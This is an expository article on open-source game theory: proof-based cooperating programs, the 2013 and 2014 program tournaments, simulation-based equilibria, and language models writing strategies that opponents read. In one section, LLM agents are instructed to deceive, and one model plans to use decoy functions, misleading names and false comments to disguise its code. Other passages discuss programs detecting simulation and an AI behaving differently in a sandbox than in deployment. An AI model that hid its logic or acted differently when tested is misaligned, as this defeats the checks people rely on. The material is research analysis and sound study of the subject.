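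The correct answer comes from Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖ*φ* for the sentence that *φ* has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. If the proof system proves □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some value, then it also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For two DupocBots, *p*(*k*) says that they cooperate. A proof of this within the limit would make them cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds and the system proves that they cooperate when *k* is large enough.

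The proof also has to be short enough for the programs to find. One proof of fixed length covers every *k* above the threshold, and applying it to a particular limit mainly adds the characters needed to write down *k*. A trillion, for example, has only thirteen digits, so as *k* grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

For two CupodBots, *p*(*k*) is the statement that they defect. A short proof of this statement would make them defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists. They find it and defect, although each would have cooperated if it had found no proof.

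Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen between institutions. Two companies may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they open their books to each other, each may conclude that the other is about to defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution should adopt DupocBot's kind of policy before it reveals its inner workings. This argument is only an analogy, because companies don't search for proofs about each other, but it describes a case in which more transparency could reduce cooperation.

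### Rewarding programs that others can read

DupocBot cooperates with many programs besides its own copies. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it always cooperates when there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. G is a function that raises the limit on proof length for opponents with longer code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, however different their code.

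DupocBot cooperates only if its opponent's cooperation is legible, meaning that it can be proved within the limit. It defects even against a program that cooperates with everyone if that program's code is too complicated for such a proof. Designers who expect to meet DupocBots therefore have a reason to write programs that are easy to analyse. They also have a reason to make their programs reward legible cooperation in others, since that is what makes a program G-fair.

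Critch and colleagues show that these results don't require players to be certain of each other's moves. They describe a randomized version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

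Another program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot, without an instruction to go first.

Speed is a serious difficulty, because a program that tries strings in alphabetical order takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. With fifty possible characters, each extra character multiplies the number of strings to check by fifty. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem, so a designer could have the program try the right proof first. Two DupocBots would then find it in a fraction of a second. But the proof's details depend on how both programs work, so the faster the search, the less the programs can differ. Too much tailoring would make them brittle, like the self-recogniser.

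The size of *k* also matters, but the theorem establishes only that some threshold exists. Levine lists calculating an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with two particular programs and a weak proof system and recording the smallest limit at which the programs cooperate.

### Checking the results by computer

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as Critch's audiences discovered. In 2026 two projects wrote such arguments in Lean, a proof language that uses a small program called the kernel to check every step.

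*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers nine programs, which make 45 pairs when each is also paired with itself. People wrote a proof of the outcome for every pair. An AI pipeline that turns plain-English descriptions of strategies into theorems checked by Lean then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help.

Duclaux and colleagues went further in November 2026, with about 159,000 lines of Lean. They designed the definitions and statements themselves, but AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean's kernel checks every proof, whoever wrote it, so readers don't have to trust the agents. Readers still have to trust that the definitions mean what they should, but Duclaux and colleagues reduce those to ten.

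More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, fills a gap in the earlier work. Löb's argument requires the system to check its own proofs, and when proofs are limited in length, the checks must be short too. Critch and colleagues assumed that the system can check any proof with another proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the original proof, and show that it is enough, so for their proof system, the result that two DupocBots cooperate no longer depends on the assumption.

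### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues had conjectured, but not proved, that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet. Symmetry doesn't prove this, because the programs use the same proof checker, without cooperation and defection swapped inside it, and so aren't perfect mirror images. If they were, they would make opposite moves, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because it is unexploitable.

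Duclaux and colleagues solve this by choosing a proof system that is itself symmetrical. They add to Peano Arithmetic one symbol for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom which says that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. The proof then runs as follows:

- Take any proof in this system and swap the two symbols throughout. The axioms of arithmetic don't contain them, and the added axiom remains true when they change places. The result is another valid proof, of exactly the same length.
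- Swap the two moves throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
- In their game, DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the moves turns one statement into the other, so the searches either both succeed or both fail.
- If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have proved something false, which soundness rules out.
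- Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and swapping two symbols wouldn't change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name partly from those two symbols, so that swapping them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The result holds for every limit *k*, including small ones, but the proof applies to their symmetrical system, not to every system that Critch and colleagues allowed.

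With Howard's payoffs and a large limit, the two programs now score as follows.

| Payoff to | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

CupodBot never does better than DupocBot here. It cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its own proof search fails. DupocBot can't prove within its limit that this search will fail, so it exploits CupodBot, which would never exploit anyone. DupocBot does cooperate with the unconditional cooperator.

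Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the examples that Critch and colleagues marked as easy. A program called DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. With a large enough limit, it defects against everyone, including an unconditional cooperator. Critch and colleagues had written that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, which seems obvious because that opponent never defects.

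DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does, because in logic "if *P* then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false. Suppose there were a short proof that DIMCID defects. The statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" would then follow at once, because its first half is false, and DIMCID would defect. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

The program's designer presumably meant to ask what the opponent *would* do if DIMCID cooperated, but the logical "if" doesn't express that question. Anyone turning a conditional promise into code could easily make the same mistake, especially as experts thought this example was easy. The correction also settles another of the open problems, because DupocBot defects against DIMCID as it would against DefectBot.

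### Proving that another search failed

Duclaux and colleagues analyse twelve programs, which make 78 pairs, and determine the outcome for 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search of the same length failed.

The result of a limited search can be proved, since the search is a finite calculation, but the shortest proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof would be of something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof within the limit, because AntiBot would have found one.

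AntiBot is an artificial case, but the same difficulty affects more ordinary matches. One example is a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it checks for by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. When it meets DupocBot, this search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that the program cooperates, but to do that it has to prove that the program's search fails. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, both get 2. If not, DupocBot defects and gets 3 while the other program gets 0.

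Duclaux and colleagues trace these cases to what they call the bounded consistency problem, which concerns the statement that no proof of at most *n* symbols leads to a contradiction. The proof system can prove this statement for each particular *n*, if only by checking every such proof. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof must grow at least as fast as some small power of *n*, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about *n* symbols are enough. If a program in one of the nine undecided pairs could prove what it needs within its limit, then about *n* symbols would be enough.

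This problem affects PrudentBot. The original PrudentBot moves from Peano Arithmetic to PA+1 to confirm that FairBot punishes defectors. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program with a limit can't move to a stronger system and can only use a larger limit. They define a PrudentBot that uses the limit *k* for both tests, and it defects against unconditional cooperators as intended. But they can't determine whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copies. Two of these PrudentBots get 2 each if a proof that the other's search fails is short enough to fit within the limit, and 1 each otherwise.

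The problem affects punishment much more than cooperation. A program can find a short proof that another will cooperate, because finding the proof can help make its conclusion true. To prove that the other would defect against a defector, the program usually has to prove that the other's search would find no proof. For now, DupocBot is the safer choice for a designer who wants cooperation between different programs with limited searches, even though it forgoes the extra unit that PrudentBot gets from an unconditional cooperator.

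In population experiments with these programs, Duclaux and colleagues must assign a result to each undecided pair. They assume that no short enough proof exists, then repeat the analysis assuming that one does.

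## Open tournaments and programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, which takes far less code than searching for a proof. In 2013 Alex Mennen invited readers of LessWrong, an internet forum whose users have a strong interest in decision theory and AI, to submit programs that could try this in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs. Each program received its opponent's source code.

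### The tournament of 2013

Entrants wrote in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, which put some people off. (The Open-Strategy Dictator Game of 2026 uses plain English.) Each entrant could submit one program, which met every other program once and had ten seconds to answer C or D. If it crashed, ran out of time or answered anything else, it got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Stalling was therefore always worse than defecting. The highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

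Twenty-one programs entered. Each would have scored 40 if they had all cooperated and 20 if they had all defected. The average score was 29.4, and Margaret Sy won with 39. Mennen's announcement, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reports that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random.

This result is only weak evidence that reading the code is useless, because it comes from a single run and so many of the programs make random choices. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When one reader of the announcement reran the whole tournament a hundred times, the average scores of these three were within 0.1 of each other, and the order at the top changed.

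| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random, four times in five |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Defected at random, half the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Defected at random, half the time |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every official game |
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated only with unconditional cooperators |

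The random programs won the tournament itself, but over many runs two programs that almost always defected did better than any of them.

### What the entrants wrote

In outline, the official winner, the winner of the reruns and one of their victims worked like this:

```
MargaretSy(opponent):
    with probability 0.8:
        defect
    otherwise:
        cooperate

Quinn(opponent):
    if opponent is an unconditional cooperator:
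        cooperate
    otherwise:
        wait nine seconds
        defect

HonoreDB(opponent):
    simulate opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot
    if it cooperates both times:
        defect
    otherwise:
        simulate opponent again and copy its move
```

Quinn's program exploited a popular test. The sample entry in the rules simulated its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and cooperated if the opponent did. Danielson's conditional cooperators can use the same shortcut. Quinn's program passed the test by cooperating with unconditional cooperators, and it defected against everyone else. Three people had submitted real unconditional cooperators, and the program scored only 2 against each of them when it could have scored 3 by defecting.

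The nine-second wait was a trap for programs like HonoreDB's, which simulated Quinn's program twice, ran out of time and got 0 instead of 1. It didn't raise Quinn's own score, so a player who cares only about their own payoff would have no reason to include it. But when there is one prize for the highest total, lowering a rival's score helps too, and several readers complained that this meant the contest was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

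Random programs such as Margaret Sy's caused the simulators a different problem, because a simulation shows the result of one draw and the program draws again in the real game. A program that simulates Margaret Sy's once and copies the result cooperates one time in five, so hers earns 1.2 on average against it, compared with 1 for a permanent defector. Randomising therefore breaks the third condition of strong transparency, that the reader can work out what the procedure will do. The odds are in the program's text, but most of the simulators didn't check for them.

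Some of the cleverer programs failed for more ordinary reasons. nshepperd wrote a relative of PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran simulations itself. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with a permanent defector and defected against itself, and recognized this as a bad sign, but left the program unchanged. One of the people behind the unconditional cooperators had first simulated the tournament in Python, using strategies that others had discussed in public, and found that unconditional cooperation did fairly well. The simulation missed the strategies of people who planned to exploit cooperators, because they had not discussed their plans publicly.

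Filan (2026) interviews the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. Oesterheld remembers the tournament as "a little bit nonsense". Programs searched each other's text for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. His description fits selbram's program, but not quite the official winner. The last-placed entry cooperated with selbram's program because that program's text contained "quine", the term for a program that reproduces its own text. selbram hadn't meant this as a trick. The program was supposed to cooperate with others that simulated their opponents properly, and selbram had expected many more of them in the tournament.

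Filan entered a later contest on Manifold, a prediction-market site, where many programs cooperated if they found a string of text that meant "I will cooperate with you". A defector can paste in the same string, so it is a green beard. Filan still thinks such simple checks were better than nothing for short programs with little time to compute. Each person could submit three entries, and there was also a betting market on the winner. Filan realised too late that the best plan was to submit two helpers that cooperated with a third program and defected against everyone else, and to bet on the third.

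### Simulating the rest of the match

In a 2014 tournament, eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds. Before each move, any program could simulate what its opponent would do, including in later rounds. After every program had played every other, the low scorers dropped out and the rest played again. The organiser repeated the whole contest 1,000 times.

CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. In 963 of the contests, these two and a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout and shared the win. All three simulated their opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. The most elaborate entry, Pip, had almost 500 dense lines of code for sorting opponents into types. It defected against a copy of itself and never got past the first stage.

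Tit for Tat has a weakness in matches of known length, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Simulating the opponent removes this weakness. CheeseBot's author described a program that cooperates until somebody defects, but in round 98 simulates what its opponent will do in rounds 99 and 100. If the opponent is going to defect in either, the program defects for the rest of the match. An opponent that would defect in the last round to gain 2 points therefore faces defection in all of the last three rounds.

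These simulations must end, because each one looks at a later round and there is a last round. We can learn less about transparency from the 2014 results than from those of 2013, because programs that meet 100 times can reward and punish each other without reading any code. But simulation worked as its users intended once it was guaranteed to stop.

### A way to end mutual simulation

A one-shot game has no later round to look at. If two programs each simulate the other and copy its move, they get stuck in an endless chain of simulations, as Danielson's robots did. A time limit stops the computation but doesn't produce a move.

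Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to give every program in the chain a small chance of answering without looking:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        simulate opponent playing against GroundedFairBot
        copy its move
```

The idea was already a few years old. A LessWrong user called solipsist had proposed the same program, under the name MimicBot, before the 2013 tournament.

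When two of these programs meet, the first cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise simulates the second. The simulated program does the same, and so on, forming a chain. The chance that none of the first *n* programs cooperates outright is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average, it contains 1/*e* programs, including the first. If *e* is 0.1, the average is ten, and the chain exceeds fifty programs in about one game in 200.

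The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on up the chain. Two grounded programs therefore always cooperate, even though each acts without simulating the other only one time in ten. The paper compares this with Tit for Tat, with the chain of simulations replacing the earlier rounds. The same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game.

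Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes two copies as a Nash equilibrium, and it is easy to check with Howard's payoffs. A permanent defector that meets the grounded program gets 3 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise:

3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*.

Cooperating would have earned it 2, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as 1 + 2*e* ≤ 2, which means *e* ≤ ½.

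An opponent might also defect only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability *x*. The grounded program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*, and the opponent expects

1 − *x* + 2(*e* + (1 − *e*)*x*) = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*x*.

When *e* is below ½, this rises steadily with *x*, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. Randomising helped the winner in 2013, but here it would earn an opponent less than always cooperating.

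A designer who chooses *e* is trading running time against losses to defectors:

| *e* | Average length of the chain against a copy | Defector's payoff | Grounded program's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The grounded program can be exploited, unlike the self-recogniser and DupocBot, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. The designer can make the resulting loss as small as they like, but *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, which implements the program in a few lines of Python, points out that the program may take a long time to run. Like FairBot, the program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators.

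In return, simulation works however the opponent's code is written, even if it contains extra spaces or is too complicated to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, which a program can run even if nobody can prove what it will output. This seems a large practical advantage over proof search for anyone who has to build such an agent.

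The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves in a simulation as it would in the real game. In a pure program game the opponent must behave the same way, because it receives the same input both times. On a real computer, a program may find clues that it is being simulated. Quinn's 2013 program checked the clock to detect any simulator that had removed the nine-second wait, although no entrant had done so.

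### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both of the others. Each program then starts two simulations with probability 1 − *e*, and each of those may start two more. If *f* is the probability that the whole tree of simulations comes to an end, then

*f* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*²,

because either the program answers at once or both of its simulations must end. The solutions are 1 and *e*/(1 − *e*), and when *e* is below ½ the smaller one is correct. With *e* at 0.1, the programs reach a decision only one time in nine. A small *e* kept defectors' gains low in the two-player game, and here it nearly guarantees that nobody moves.

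Simulating one other player, chosen at random, is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. If everyone copies a randomly simulated player, a defection spreads to the other two often enough to make it unprofitable, provided *e*, the chance that a program cooperates without simulating anyone, is at most ⅓. This works without the players knowing who defected first because they punish by defecting, which hurts everybody.

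In some games, a player needs to know who defected first in order to punish the right player. Suppose there are three players, and one of them can punish only by taking money from one of the other two and giving it to the other. This player simulates Column and sees it defect. Column may have defected first, or it may have been responding to a defection by the third player in a simulation further down. If the third player defected first, fining Column would reward the third player for it.

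In the paper's solution, each program sets the maximum depth of its simulations in advance. It reads a string of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below *e*. If the count is zero, it moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players at every smaller count, by giving them the same string with some numbers removed from the front. The simulations can't go deeper than the original count, so they end, and they produce a history of simulated rounds that the program can use to identify who defected first. The number of simulations still grows very quickly, but most are duplicates, which a program can avoid repeating by storing its results.

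If all the players read the same random string, these programs can sustain any payoffs that a joint plan can produce, as long as every player gets more than their threat point. This is almost the same range that Kalai and colleagues reached with commitment devices, and no program has to compare texts.

Without a shared string, some of these equilibria disappear. In the paper's example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate alone defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. They can stop him only if both hire lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9.

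Suppose the first pirate defects three times in four, according to his own random numbers. Each of the others simulates him using different random numbers, so each sees a defection at most three times in four, independently of the other. Even if they hire a lawyer every time they see a defection, they both hire one only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others defect in reply instead, he still gains, averaging about 10.66. The paper proves that without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating, although programs that compare texts can.

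The trouble comes from a punishment that works only if two players carry it out at the same time. In many games, each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Howard's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such game, since cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. For these games, the paper proves that its programs can sustain any payoffs that independently chosen moves can produce and that give every player more than their threat point. The game with the fines is also of this kind, so simulation solves it even without a shared string.

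### Paying to simulate

So far, simulation has taken time but has not reduced a program's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that research on mutual simulation typically assumes this. Deducting some payoff for each simulation would undermine the grounded program in the same way that deducting payoff for questions undermined Danielson's robots. Two grounded programs would each earn a little less than 2, while a program that cooperated with a grounded opponent without simulating it would earn the full 2.

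*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler case in which only one player can simulate the other. That player gives up some of its payoff to simulate, then makes the best reply to what it sees. This can't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is the best reply to either move. Nigel Howard's table had the same result for a player who sees the other's act but not the other's policy. The grounded program does better because it copies what it sees, even when another reply would give it a higher payoff.

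One-sided simulation is useful when the problem is a lack of trust. In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and can hire an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation she walks away, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it.

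Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, before deciding. She doesn't always do so in the new equilibrium, and Bobble doesn't always cooperate. Two conditions fix how often they do:

- Bobble must gain the same from both moves. Cooperating earns it $25,000. Defecting earns it $150,000, but only if Alice trusts it without checking, so she must do this one time in six.
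- Alice must gain the same from checking as from trusting blindly. A check costs $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so Bobble must defect 7 per cent of the time.

Alice then expects to gain $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas before, both gained nothing. Walking away is still an equilibrium if Alice expects Bobble to defect.

If the price of a simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still checks five times in six, because how often she checks depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble now defects only 1 per cent of the time but still expects $25,000, so Alice gets the whole benefit of the lower price, and her expected gain rises to $23,750.

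Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation takes little enough from the simulator's payoff, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. In some other games it harms the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary, because the simulated player can commit to a move and the simulator can then only choose the best response to it. One of their games has an equilibrium that gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. Free simulation adds another that gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2.

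Simulation can also hurt both players when their cooperation depends on one of them being partly opaque. Suppose two people could start a business together and earn 100 each, kept in an account protected by the second person's password. A wrong guess at the password would send the first person to prison, so without simulation the second person can safely go ahead. If the first person can easily simulate the second choosing a password, the money is no longer safe, so the second person refuses to take part and neither earns anything.

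Alice's sandbox is useful only if the AI she tests is the one that later handles her money. Bobble could give her false code or change the code after she checks it. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the AI can't tell a simulation from the real thing, or at least can't act on the difference. They expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable.

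## Language models writing programs for each other to read

The programs in the 2013 tournament received each other's code but could do little with it, and three entries that ignored it took the top places. A language model can read a program more like a programmer would. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington replace the human entrants with language models. Each model writes a program, sees its score, reads the opponent's program and then writes another.

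### How well the models read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict behaviour from code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperated. They then ran the strategies to check the answers. In a harder version, they removed the comments and replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings, so that models couldn't rely on helpful names.

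| Model | Correct, answering at once | Correct, reasoning first | Correct, reasoning first, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| o4-mini (always reasons first) | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

Without reasoning, Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss. Scrambling the names lowered the better models' scores by only a few points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on the 85 strategies that make random choices, which had also defeated most of the simulators in 2013.

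This is a narrow test of reading, though. The right answer is "yes" for both Tit for Tat and an unconditional cooperator, and a model that can't tell the two apart can't predict whether defection would be punished. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also don't report how many of the 239 strategies cooperate, so it is unclear how much better 87.6 per cent is than the score from always giving the same answer.

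### Ten matches, with a rewrite after each

In the main experiment, two copies of Kimi K2 played ten matches against each other, and each match lasted ten moves. A match went like this:

1. Each model reads the program its opponent used in the previous match, along with the results so far, and writes a plan in English.
2. The model turns the plan into a Python function. The opponent never sees the plan.
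3. The two functions play the match. On every move, each function receives the history of moves, its own code and the opponent's current code.

Each side therefore has two readers. The model understands code fairly well but is shown only the opponent's previous program. The function receives the current one but can't call a model, so it has to rely on simpler tools such as text searches.

One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take whichever coin is nearest, about half the coins go to the player of the other colour, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

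Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals. A payoff maximiser had to maximise and defend its score. A cooperative agent had to do so as cooperatively as it could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though it could defend itself. A deceptive agent could mislead the opponent wherever that helped, and was told that the opponent would later read its code.

They ran every pairing ten times. All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. Payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the order varied between pairings. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

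GPT-4o compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and judged only 9.9 per cent to be unrelated. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness, and payoff maximisers mixed attack and defence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from match to match and ended up as variants of Tit for Tat. In the Coin Game, they grew more complicated until just before the end.

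### A deceptive program

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full one deceptive agent's plan and program, from the ninth match of a Coin Game against a payoff maximiser. The opponent's previous program had chosen its coin by a fixed rule, with no randomness, so the agent planned to predict the opponent's next step, pick the best reply, and hide that it was doing so. The plan included a decoy function that would look like the real decision, harmless-sounding names for the parts that did the predicting, and a comment falsely describing the program as an ordinary greedy rule with a small improvement.

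In outline, the finished program works like this:

```
DeceptiveCoinPlayer(board, histories, own_code, opponent_code):
    for each possible move:
        predict the opponent's move,
            using a copy of the rule from its last program
        value = own gain - opponent's gain
    make the move with the highest value
```

The program never reads `opponent_code`. Its prediction relies on the old rule, which the model copied from the opponent's text into the program, so the prediction is out of date if the opponent has changed its rule since the eighth match.

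Very little of the planned deception made it into the code. The program has no decoy and no comments, and anyone who reads the main loop can see the prediction. It also gives the copied rule the two coins in the wrong order, so it predicts that the opponent will prefer the wrong colour. The goal was a high score, but the program maximises its lead, which makes hurting the opponent worthwhile in itself, as it was for Quinn in 2013.

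Each model reads the same code that will run, so a program can mislead its reader only by being hard to understand. Harmless-sounding names would probably do little to disguise a program, because the models Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested lost only a few points when the names were meaningless, although they didn't test names chosen to mislead.

The delay between matches gives a deceiver a better opportunity. A model reads its opponent's program from the previous match, so an agent can submit a friendly program in one match and an exploiter in the next. The model has then read a different program from the one being played, so the second condition of strong transparency fails. The opposing function does receive the exploiter's text, but it is worse than the model at interpreting it.

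We don't know how often any of this worked. Nearly all the feints GPT-4o found were by the deceptive agents, but it had read their private plans and their opponents hadn't, so its count measures attempts to mislead.

### A cooperative program

The clearest cooperative example comes from a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked it for programs that cooperate with *similar* programs, a looser version of Howard's self-recogniser. They print part of the instructions but no finished program. One that followed their suggestions might look like this:

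```
SimilarityCooperator(histories, own_code, opponent_code):
    if opponent_code seems to check for programs like itself,
       or is very short,
       or mentions cooperating more often than defecting:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        play Tit for Tat
```

This program does use the opponent's current text, but about as crudely as the 2013 entrants did. It counts words, which is a green-beard test. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) avoids such crude reading by having a language model interpret the strategies during play.

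Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated on 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again on 305 of 306 moves. These counts would fit unbroken cooperation in eight runs and cooperation that failed almost at once in the other two, though other patterns are possible.

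Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to know whether programs with different source code could cooperate without prior agreement, and they mostly could. But two Tit for Tat programs, which ignore each other's code, would have cooperated on every move. Reading the code may not have increased cooperation here, and may even have reduced it.

### Which instructions survive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the payoffs for each pairing and applied replicator dynamics to find out which goal would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over every mixed starting population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable, so the result depends on the starting mixture.

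They call such end points approximate program equilibria, which seems too strong, because these dynamics compare only three sets of instructions rather than all possible programs.

The stable population of deceptive agents needn't consist of defectors, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma drifted towards Tit for Tat, and two such programs cooperate with each other whatever their authors intended.

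### Repetition or readable code?

Two agents that play a ten-move match and then nine more matches can have good reasons to cooperate without reading each other's code. An opponent playing something like Tit for Tat may punish a defection on the next move, and the opposing model may rewrite its program to punish it in the next match. The opposing program may also punish the defection immediately, if it has read the agent's code and predicted the move. Only this last kind of punishment requires code that is readable during play.

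Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't separate these explanations. They ran no experiments with the code hidden, and none in which the agents meet only once and make a single move. All their experiments together cost less than $50 in computing, so adding these would be cheap.

Their own measurements suggest that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma came mostly from repeated play. The programs' decisions depended most on the opponent's text in the first match, when the models had no earlier program to study. This dependence then dropped sharply as the programs came to rely on the history of moves. The researchers also suggest that the cooperative agents survived because strategies like Tit for Tat are effective and easy to write. The models kept reading each other's programs between matches, and nearly all reacted to what they read, but nobody knows whether this made them more cooperative.

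The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are probably outdated. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but two studies from 2026 test newer ones with the code hidden.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. The strategies received only past moves as input. They then competed in populations of twelve agents, in which more successful attitudes spread until only one remained. From an equal start, the aggressive attitude won between 2 and 27 per cent of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and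 prompt, and the neutral one in the other two.

Cooperation was more fragile when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random. The aggressive attitude then won between 52 and 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance.

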